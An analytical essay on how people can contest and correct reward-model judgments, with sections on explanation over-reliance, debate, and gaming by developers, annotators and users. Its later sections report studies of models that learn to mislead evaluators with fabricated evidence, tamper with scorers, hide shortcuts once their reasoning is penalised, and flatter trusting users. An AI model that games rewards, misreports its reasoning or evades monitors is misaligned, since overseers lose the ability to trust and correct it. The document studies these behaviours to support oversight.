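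It seems possible to apply this algorithm to a reward model, though nobody appears to have tried it. Bradley–Terry scores also predict a yes-or-no outcome, namely whether an annotator will prefer one response to the other. A challenger could specify all the pairs that compare a concise answer with a padded one. If annotators choose the concise answer 57% of the time and the reward model predicts 45%, the error is again 0.12. Challengers could use component scores to find such groups, for instance by looking up every pair in which the winner scored higher only on clarity.

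The repair would be harder. Raising a probability from 45% to 57% means raising the concise answer's score by about 0.48 relative to the other answer, but raising one from 80% to 92% takes about 1.06. So the developer couldn't give every concise answer the same bonus. After several corrections, the probabilities might not fit any set of scores, because answer A could beat B, B could beat C and C could beat A. It would probably be better to treat an accepted challenge as a reason to retrain the reward model, then measure the group's error again on new cases.

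The algorithm also treats the recorded outcomes as true. That is reasonable when the outcome is a disease, but a reward model's outcomes are annotators' choices, so someone who thinks the annotators were biased would need different evidence.

### Correcting the trained model

None of these corrections changes a chatbot that has already learned from the old scores. If a product uses the reward model to choose between candidate answers, users could benefit from a correction straight away. Otherwise, they have to wait until the chatbot is trained again.

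OpenAI had this problem when ChatGPT began mentioning goblins too often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the mentions rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for two thirds of them, though it produced only 2.5% of responses. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the company used its coding agent to compare training outputs with and without goblins, and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them.

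OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Even without the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its prompt in the coding tool Codex. OpenAI had full access to its own models and didn't have to persuade anyone, so an outside challenger would probably take longer to get a fault corrected, and more models could learn it in the meantime.

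When a developer does retrain, the version of the language model it starts from affects the result. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of collecting new preferences, retraining the reward model and training a language model on its scores. Starting each round from a copy of the language model that had never had reward training worked reliably. When they continued from later versions, the model often failed to recover from early damage. The language model had 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a larger reward model stood in for human annotators. If the result holds for commercial chatbots, a full remedy could mean repeating all of the reward training. Combining the preference data from every round also gave much better results, which suggests adding corrected examples to the old data rather than replacing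 it.

In two of the experiments described above, researchers then trained language models with the improved rewards. Li and colleagues' model improved from 15.2 to 21.4 on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 19.2 when the judge had learned only from labels. Liu and colleagues started with a model that averaged 274 words per answer. Training with the original reward model increased this to 331 words, while training with the edited one increased it to only 285. Both teams started from models that had not yet trained on the faulty rewards, so their results don't show whether a corrected reward model can fix a chatbot that has already learned the fault.

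A developer can't retrain a chatbot after every successful appeal, so it would have to collect corrections for the next training run. It should then tell the challenger which version of the chatbot will be the first trained with the corrected scores, and roughly when. This requires a record of which reward model it used to train each version. The developer should then test the new version on prompts like those in the complaint. If the behaviour is still there, the reward model may not have been the cause.

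Developers can't leave dangerous faults in place until the next training run. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the developer needs a stopgap within days, such as an instruction in the prompt or a block on the answer. The developer should also warn users who received that answer, if it can identify them.

If a vendor penalised annotators for disagreeing with the faulty scores, it should recalculate the ratings of everyone affected, including annotators who never appealed. The developer has to tell the vendor which scores were wrong so that it can do this.

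## Do people read the explanations correctly?

Before a developer can correct a reward model, someone has to notice that a judgment is wrong. Explanations should help people notice, but they can also lead people to accept a judgment they would otherwise have questioned. No published study appears to have tested whether component scores help people find a reward model's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from experiments with game-playing agents, AI fact-checkers and AI judges.

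### Reward bars in games

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 students with no background in AI for *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. Some also saw reward bars, which showed how many points the agent expected from each type of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort. Others saw maps of the features the agent was responding to, both bars and maps, or neither.

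Students who saw reward bars gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent made decisions. Eight students, all of whom had seen the bars, also noticed that the agent's estimates wrongly included large penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies. This is encouraging for challengers, because the agent never attacked a friendly fort if it had another option, so its play alone would not have revealed the fault. But about half of the students saw the bars, and most of them missed the fault.

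The reward bars did not reliably help students predict the agent's next move. At one decision point, every student who had only the bars predicted the wrong move. Students with both kinds of explanation did worst at three decision points where students with no explanation did best. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Some complained that there was too much to take in. ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores, each with a weight and a verbosity penalty, could easily have the same effect.

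In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked online participants which of two rewards, such as going faster or keeping to the right-hand lane, weighed more in an agent's decisions. After screening, there were 127 participants for a driving game and 159 for Pacman. In both games, people who saw reward bars were significantly more accurate.

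The researchers also tested a policy summary, which shows the moments when an agent's choice mattered most. It helped in Pacman but not in the driving game, and adding it to the reward bars made no significant difference overall. It may have helped in close cases, such as a driving agent that got 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with the bars and the summary ranked these correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those with the bars and randomly chosen moments, but this difference could be chance. Those with the summary alone were correct 26% of the time, and those with neither the bars nor the summary 18%.

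People who saw reward bars did better than those who saw only videos, but they were hardly more confident or satisfied. A developer therefore can't tell whether an explanation works by asking people if they found it helpful.

Both experiments tested reward bars under favourable conditions. The bars showed the agent's real estimates, and Septon and colleagues asked about priorities, which the bars display almost directly. Someone contesting a reward judgment has a harder task, because they have to decide whether an accuracy score of 2.5 is right for a particular response, and the score may not measure accuracy.

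### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An explanation fails when people accept a wrong judgment (over-reliance) or reject a right one (under-reliance). *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, measured both. Online raters decided whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Nine groups saw different parts of this output, and a tenth worked without help.

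The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right on 60.5% of them, while unassisted raters averaged 69.3%. Appealed cases may be similar, since people are more likely to dispute a reward model's weaker judgments. The table shows how often raters were right.

| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When the assistant's verdict was wrong |
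|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
| Two full explanations with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest explanations reduced under-reliance the most but also caused the most over-reliance, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence level but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. It helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when the assistant was wrong.

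Even this benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. By a later round, their unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the assistant's full output made them significantly less accurate than working alone. An explanation that helps new annotators could therefore hinder experienced ones.

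Component scores seem closer to verdicts than to evidence. A reviewer who sees an accuracy score of 4.5 learns ProbeRM's rating but has nothing to check. An LLM judge that quotes the sentence it marked down gives the reviewer more to check, though Jain and colleagues' results suggest the quotation may be more useful without the judge's verdict next to it.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

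Reward training could make errors harder to spot if it favours answers that merely sound right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

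| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the answers were correct, and the evaluators spent at least as long on them as before. After training, one model supported wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence, including made-up statistics. The other wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed more thorough ones.

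Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the original code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument but could not check it. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

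Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting less accurate. They did not rerun the other two versions or the human evaluations. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

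The original evaluators had the passages and still accepted many wrong answers, so the experiment shows that people under time pressure can be misled by such arguments. It is much weaker evidence that normal training produces these arguments. The experiment gives challengers another reason to ask what input the reward model received.

In a related experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and "paltering". Paltering means misleading people with true statements. The experiment measured ratings and wording, so it doesn't show whether the evaluators became worse at spotting errors.

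### When AI judges read explanations

A developer might have an LLM judge review appeals instead of a person, but AI judges can over-rely on explanations too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models that process both images and text, and no human judges. Each model saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers then added an explanation supporting the answer and changed nothing else.

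Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones on average. With a plain explanation, they rejected only 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of right ones. To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling the answers apart or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

discrimination = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

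strictness = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. With the average rates above, discrimination rises from about 0.54 to 0.61 and strictness drops from about −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers' own estimates, which average over the judges, also show a clear drop in strictness but no clear change in discrimination. The explanations mostly made the judges more willing to accept any answer.

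Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges also accepted more right answers. A developer who tested an explanation only by overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

Arguments written to be persuasive had about the same effect as plain explanations. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges stricter, so the effect depended on the explanation supporting the answer being judged. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but it raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0.

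Reading the original judge's reasons before reviewing an appeal could make an LLM judge more likely to uphold the verdict, whether or not the verdict was right. The raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment showed a similar weakness when the assistant was wrong, but we can't estimate how large the effect would be in people from the study of multimodal judges.

### Adding a critic

One remedy is to let someone argue the other side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI models in all the roles. A strong model solved a problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the one-sided version, the strong model also defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic (another copy of the strong model) first said whether it agreed with the solution, then both argued their positions. The critic was free to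 agree.

The problems were 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and nearly 1,000 programming tasks, all with answers that a computer could check. The table shows how often the judge was wrong.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solution only | After one advocate | After one critique | After a full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
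| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 30.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 21.7% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 16.7% | 18.1% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

For the first pair, debate reduced the number of puzzles the judge got wrong from 23 to 10, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The next two pairs also improved significantly. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the improvement from a single critique. On programming tasks, a second independent advocate did not help the judge the way a critic did.

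Debate made no significant difference for the last two pairs. Their critics were no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was 0. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

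How much debate helped also depended on the judge. On a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 14.0 points higher after a debate than after hearing one advocate. The gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and to 3.3 points with a stronger judge and the original prompt. In both cases, the judge scored higher after hearing one advocate than it had in the original setup.

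This may explain why two opposing explanations didn't help Jain and colleagues' raters. Both came from an assistant that was less accurate than the raters on those sentences and had to argue for both verdicts, true or not. People can use debates about as well as some models can, at least on controversial factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o.

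In an appeal, the challenger would be the critic. If they know more than the reviewer about the disputed point, as a pharmacist might about a dose, one specific objection could be enough. The reviewer should have to record how they checked the objection, for example by looking up the dose or running the program. A long exchange between the challenger and the developer would probably take more time and effort without changing many decisions.

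Unlike the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, challengers always disagree with the judgment. An objection is itself evidence when it comes from a critic who was free to agree, but a challenger's objection is only as good as its content. A reviewer who can't check that content could ask an independent expert who doesn't know which side the challenger is on. The experiment also used problems with definite answers, so it gives little guidance on disputes about tone or clarity.

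### What to show a reviewer

The evidence is strongest for providing sources. It includes Jain and colleagues' results and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. This fits an earlier finding, summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile. A reviewer checking an accuracy score needs the disputed claim and a reliable source, while one checking a compliance score needs the exact instruction and the part of the response that allegedly breaks it.

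A reviewer who sees the passage that supposedly justifies a low score should also see the passage the challenger relies on, because evidence from one side can make a wrong answer look better even when it points to something real. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. This fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, which was a real part of the image.

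Uncertainty estimates may be more useful for choosing which judgments people should review than for showing to reviewers. Jain and colleagues' assistant gave fairly accurate confidence levels, but showing them alongside its verdicts led people to rely on it too much. When the researchers instead sent people only the low-confidence sentences, with quoted evidence, accuracy on the full set rose to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. A developer could likewise use the uncertainty estimates in Laguna and colleagues' reward model to decide which disputed scores people should review first.

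Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations that contrasted the case for and against an answer reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Reviewers of a reward judgment need to see both responses anyway, but developers should check whether showing them side by side also makes reviewers overturn correct judgments.

Making people think before they see the AI's view may also help. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make a decision first. A reviewer could score the disputed component before seeing the reward model's score. Prompts that only encourage reflection have weaker support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-generated plans and drafts for errors. Those who got prompts about a plan's assumptions were more accurate than those who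 got "what if" questions, but neither group was significantly more accurate than people who got no prompt.

The order and amount of information also matter, because the students who received both kinds of explanation struggled. A reviewer could start with the two responses, the challenger's objection and the relevant source, and open the other component scores and weights only when checking whether a correction would change the winner.

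## Who could game the explanations or the appeals?

The raters and judges in those experiments had nothing to gain from a wrong verdict, but developers, annotators and users involved in an appeal often do have something to gain from one. Training also favours whatever raises the trained model's score, which can include reasons that only look right, even though the model has no stake in the outcome.

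### Developers who choose what to explain

A developer that discourages challenges saves the cost of reviewing them and perhaps of retraining a model. It can usually discourage them without lying, by choosing among several true explanations. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out that different methods can explain the same decision differently, and even one method can produce several explanations.

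In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn that advice about getting a better decision next time is especially open to explanation hacking. They compare the problem to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports whichever gives a significant result. For example, an applicant who is told only to reduce their debt may never ask whether the lender's model also counted their age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should aim at understanding rather than this kind of advice.

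A developer has the same kind of choice when explaining component scores. In the earlier five-component example, answer B won by 0.30 points although answer A led by a full point on accuracy. The developer could truthfully tell an annotator that B was clearer and followed the request better. The minimal sufficient explanation from research on games would list the same two advantages and omit accuracy, the score the annotator would most want to contest.

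A developer could also rig the model. Experiments with loan data show that a developer can train a model to look fair to an auditor who searches for counterfactuals using unaltered data, because people in two groups seem to need changes of similar size to get a loan. But if the lender first makes a tiny alteration to the data of people in one group, the same search finds that much smaller changes would get them approved.

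A developer could commit to one format for every explanation before it knows which judgments people will dispute, just as scientists guard against p-hacking by registering their analysis before they see the results. Each explanation would give the weights and all the component scores for both responses, and an auditor could recompute a random sample. A fixed format wouldn't expose a rigged model, but letting challengers test their own edits might, since the developer can't predict all of them.

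### Models that learn to look compliant

Current models differ widely in how often they game a score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports on December tests by the safety firm Gray Swan of whether agents would tamper with a scorer or meet a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gaming an explanation can be subtler, because the response may look exactly as it should.

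A reward model usually gets only the text of a response as input, so it can't detect whether the stated reasons produced the answer. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a small language model algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and instructed it not to use the solution. When they selected the response that a reward model scored highest out of 16, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that disclosed using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

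Those figures make the reward model look worse than it was. Ferreira and colleagues also replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, to measure how much the answers depended on it. The right solution added 18.8 points to accuracy without the reward model's selection and 15.0 points with it. So selection made the answers more accurate without making them depend more on the forbidden help.

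Their other test is stronger evidence of a problem. The model had to choose a male or female pronoun in sentences about people such as a toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes. Selection by the reward model raised the share of stereotyped choices from 56.7% to 72.4%. The gap between sentences that named the profession and those that said only "person" grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, so the model's choices depended more on the profession. Admissions rose much less, from 23.3% to 30.3%. Many of these responses could score high on compliance if judged by the text alone, and an annotator who read them would find little to contest.

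Ferreira and colleagues address this by running the model again without the forbidden cue and telling the reward model whether the answer changed. This reduced misleading explanations in both tests. But a developer has to know which cue to remove, and for most complaints about a chatbot, nobody knows that in advance.

#### Google's training accident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any model that Google released. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security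 Report*, Google, 2026, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026).

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted telltale words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though it had grown by a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

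Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. A technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during training for Claude Mythos. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure only creates an opportunity to reward misleading reasons, so the 8% figure doesn't measure the harm.

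Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that added a component score for "sound reasoning" could create the same pressure deliberately. The judges that Li and colleagues trained on human critiques might be vulnerable too, because training gave them a bonus for covering the points people cared about. A judge could learn to write those points while its verdict depended on something else. A counterfactual test, which changes the features named in a critique and checks whether the verdict changes, would help to detect this.

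#### Biases that come with good answers

A model's own answers can also bias the data that its reward model learns from. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case by training a small language model to write good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Between similar answers, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because the good answers contained the word, 41.21% of the training pairs had a winner with it and a loser without it, while only 0.12% had the reverse. Human judges produced a similar imbalance.

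The reward model trained on these pairs scored answers containing "AI" 5.84 on average, and similar answers without it 5.23. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 0.61 gap predicts a 65% chance that an annotator would prefer the answer with the word. After training on these rewards, the language model used the word in nearly 100% of its answers, up from 19.4%. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers also amplified more harmful biases, including sexism and promotion of Tesla.

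Component scores would solve only part of this problem. They would record some of the reasons that a bare preference leaves out, so a reward model would be less likely to treat the word as a sign of quality. However, Hahm and colleagues found that the bias also grew when they picked answers using outside reward models that didn't favour the word. The biased answers were better, so correct scores for clarity and accuracy would still select them.

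The bias didn't grow when the answers with and without the word were about equally good. A developer who finds such a bias could therefore add equally good answers without the bias to the candidates. Hahm and colleagues tried other remedies, which either failed or made the answers worse. They created the link between bias and quality on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that models create such a link on their own.

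*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining the reward model on the language model's latest answers, as a safeguard, can reinforce the reward model's mistakes. The language model moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers become data for the next reward model. Ordinary training ignores this effect because it treats the reward model as fixed. In small experiments, retraining was especially likely to reinforce mistakes when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

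Gauthier and colleagues add a penalty based on how the model's answers would shift the next reward model. The penalty prevented the collapse in simulations and with a language model of about a billion parameters. A simpler precaution is to keep some test cases that the trained model did not help produce.

### Annotators who copy the score

An annotator who loses work for disagreeing with a reward model has a reason to copy it. Suppose a careful annotator picks the better of two answers 85% of the time and the reward model does so 80% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 71% of pairs: 68% where both are right and 3% where both are wrong. A vendor that required 75% agreement would drop this annotator, even though they are more accurate than the model, and keep someone who copied every score, since that person would agree 100% of the time.

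Copied labels also hide the reward model's mistakes, since the model appears to match human judgment perfectly. Retraining on those labels would make it more confident in the preferences it already had. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem for rejected applicants. If many of them follow a model's advice, they can change the data enough that the refitted model no longer accepts people who took that advice.

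Component scores make copying harder to detect because they give annotators a reason to copy as well as an answer. An annotator who sees a high clarity score can write that the response was easy to follow without having read it closely. Some copying could also be unintentional. No experiment appears to have tested whether annotators change their labels to match component scores, but the raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment relied too much on the AI's verdicts, even when those verdicts were wrong.

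A vendor could record each annotator's choice before showing the scores, and could also mix in expert-checked pairs that the reward model gets wrong. On 20 such pairs, the careful annotator would get about 17 right, and someone who copied the model would get none. The main expense would be the experts' time.

Annotators can also mislabel to influence the result. When choosing between two answers, they can only vote for the one they prefer, but when scoring components they can exaggerate. An annotator who wants an inaccurate answer to win could give it full marks for clarity, which is much harder to disprove than an accuracy score.

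The way a developer combines scores affects how much an annotator can gain by misreporting. Suppose one annotator thinks an answer deserves 3 for clarity, and four others give it 4, 4, 5 and 5. The average is 4.2. By reporting 1 instead of 3, the annotator can pull the average down to 3.8, but the median stays at 4. If the developer uses the median, and annotators want a component's combined score to be as close as possible to the score they think is right, none of them can gain by misreporting alone.

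The median can hide minority views, which is a serious drawback when annotators represent a community. Suppose three of the five give an offensive joke 5 for tone and the other two give it 1. The median is 5, the same as if nobody had objected. A developer who wants to know about minority views needs the full set of scores and has to look for exaggeration in other ways, such as asking annotators to point to the words that justify an extreme score.

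### Users who reward flattery or flood the channel

Users can push a reward towards flattery without trying to game anything. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the following month that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Offline tests and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery and went ahead with the release.

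Suppose an honest answer scores 4 for quality and 2 for user approval, a flattering one scores 3 and 5, and the developer adds w times the approval score to the quality score. The honest answer gets 4 + 2w and the flattering one gets 3 + 5w, so the flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds one third. An auditor could contest that weight before release if the formula were published, but would have to infer it from the model's behaviour if given only a single score.

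Appeals could create the same pressure, because people are more likely to complain when a chatbot tells them they're wrong. A developer that retrained on every complaint would repeat the GPT-4o mistake. But an appeal can at least require more than a thumbs-down. The reviewer should ask what was wrong with the answer and ignore how many people disliked it, unless the dispute is about what a community wants.

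Organised groups could also crowd out other people's appeals by filing many of their own. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 appeals a day and normally receive 80. If a group adds 400 and reviewers choose at random, they will reach only about 17 of the original 80, even if the group loses every appeal it files. The group could be a company that wants its products recommended, or people who want a chatbot to take their side in a political dispute.

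#### Paying for corrections on Weibo

Paying for challenges would give people another reason to submit them. The Chinese social network Weibo lets users write corrections to other people's posts and displays the ones it approves. In May 2025 it began paying 5–50 yuan for eligible corrections that it approved. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 90 days of payments with a forecast based on the 90 days before.

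The number of contributors and corrections rose sharply while average quality stayed close to the forecast, which is reassuring about paying challengers. But it was unclear whether Weibo displayed more corrections as a result, and each correction received fewer likes, comments and reposts than expected. Over the whole study, from 2023 to 2026, only 7.9% of corrections were visible on the original post when the researchers looked. Another 54.5% were not displayed, and most of the rest belonged to posts the researchers could no longer open.

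The finding about quality has some weaknesses. Lin and colleagues used a small language model to score each correction on five qualities, including evidence and fluency, and took the plain average, much like ProbeRM's rule. Polished writing could raise that average without making a correction more accurate. Lin and colleagues also had no access to Weibo's approval records, so they couldn't tell how many submissions its reviewers had rejected. Without a similar platform that didn't pay, they couldn't rule out other causes for the changes.

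Weibo limits the incentive to flood the system by paying only for the first approved correction on a post, and for no more than three corrections per account per day. This caps a contributor's fixed payments at 150 yuan a day. Paying only the first person discourages duplicates, but it could also encourage people to submit before checking their evidence. In interviews, contributors said that verification was demanding and the review process was hard to understand. A developer that paid for successful challenges to a reward model would therefore need to hire more reviewers, and make their decisions easier to understand, before the extra challenges arrived.

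### What the safeguards cost honest challengers

Query limits make it harder to reverse-engineer a reward model, but organised groups can get around them more easily than individuals. Under the 50-query limit that Stewart suggests, 20 people working together would have 1,000 queries, while a lone challenger would have only 50 to find the evidence that Huang and Grote expect them to produce. A developer could instead start with a low limit and raise it once someone has found a specific problem.

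Requiring evidence has a similar drawback. Language models can write a long, plausible complaint in seconds, so asking for a detailed statement does little to stop a group trying to flood the channel. But it discourages people who are busy or unsure of their writing, as AppealMod's form put off many Reddit users who weren't abusive. It would be fairer to ask only for the sentence that contains the error and a source that contradicts it. Challengers without a source should still be able to ask for help, especially when the developer holds the relevant records.

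Random review places almost no burden on honest challengers. Suppose 10% of accepted appeals relied on fabricated evidence. If an independent team rechecked 30 accepted appeals at random, it would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one fabrication (1 − 0.9³⁰). The team should also recheck some rejected appeals, because otherwise reviewers would learn that only accepting an appeal could get them into trouble. Checking a random sample of judgments that nobody appealed would show whether the appeals are representative of the model's mistakes.

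Developers also need separate data to check whether a correction worked. This data should include a random sample of ordinary judgments, labelled by people who played no part in the appeals. If developers retrained on half of the successful appeals and tested only on the other half, an organised group that had submitted most of the appeals would bias both halves, and the correction would appear to work. Developers can keep the test cases secret without hiding anything a challenger needs for their own dispute.

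### Secrecy and visible exploits

Developers can reasonably object to publishing scores and weights, because keeping them secret can make it harder for people to game them. A company that knew a reward model's weights could write promotional text that scored well, and an annotator who knew them could more easily choose which scores to exaggerate.

Secrecy does much less to stop the trained model from gaming the scores. Training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers whether or not anyone outside the company knows the formula. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to mention AI even though its training used a single score that wasn't broken into named parts. Secrecy also hides errors from the people most likely to notice them, as the Houston teachers found. So a developer has a stronger reason to withhold test cases, or to delay releasing scores until annotators have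 finished, than to hide the criteria and weights permanently.

Another option is to look for exploits before the model learns them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), one language model performs a task using written instructions. A second model reads the results and rewards, then rewrites the instructions to earn a higher reward. Anyone can read what the system has learned because it is stored in the instructions rather than in model parameters.

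Biddulph and Carroll tested this with rewards that had known flaws. In one setting, which imitated the danger of learning from user feedback, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, such as whether new streetlights were spying on them. The reward favoured giving a sensible answer to users who were sceptical of AI, but agreeing with those who trusted it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to treat the two groups differently, and its written reasoning rarely explained why. The optimised instructions clearly described the strategy of agreeing with trusting users.

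In three settings, an AI monitor detected frequent exploitation more reliably from the optimised instructions than from the reasoning of models trained in the ordinary way. When another language model deleted the harmful instructions, exploitation fell and the system scored better on a measure of what the researchers actually wanted.

The experiments made the exploits relatively easy to find. In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked the second model to look for ways to exploit the reward, and they told the model editing the instructions which exploit to remove. The exploits were also simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, so the instructions had an advantage over reasoning as evidence.

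Even so, a developer could run this kind of search on a decomposed reward before training and show auditors the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model, so the search would add relatively little computation. If the best instructions told the model to repeat the user's opinion or add unnecessary headings, an auditor could challenge the responsible criterion or weight before any user saw the behaviour. If the search found nothing, the auditor would still need to test the trained model, because longer training might find an exploit the search missed.
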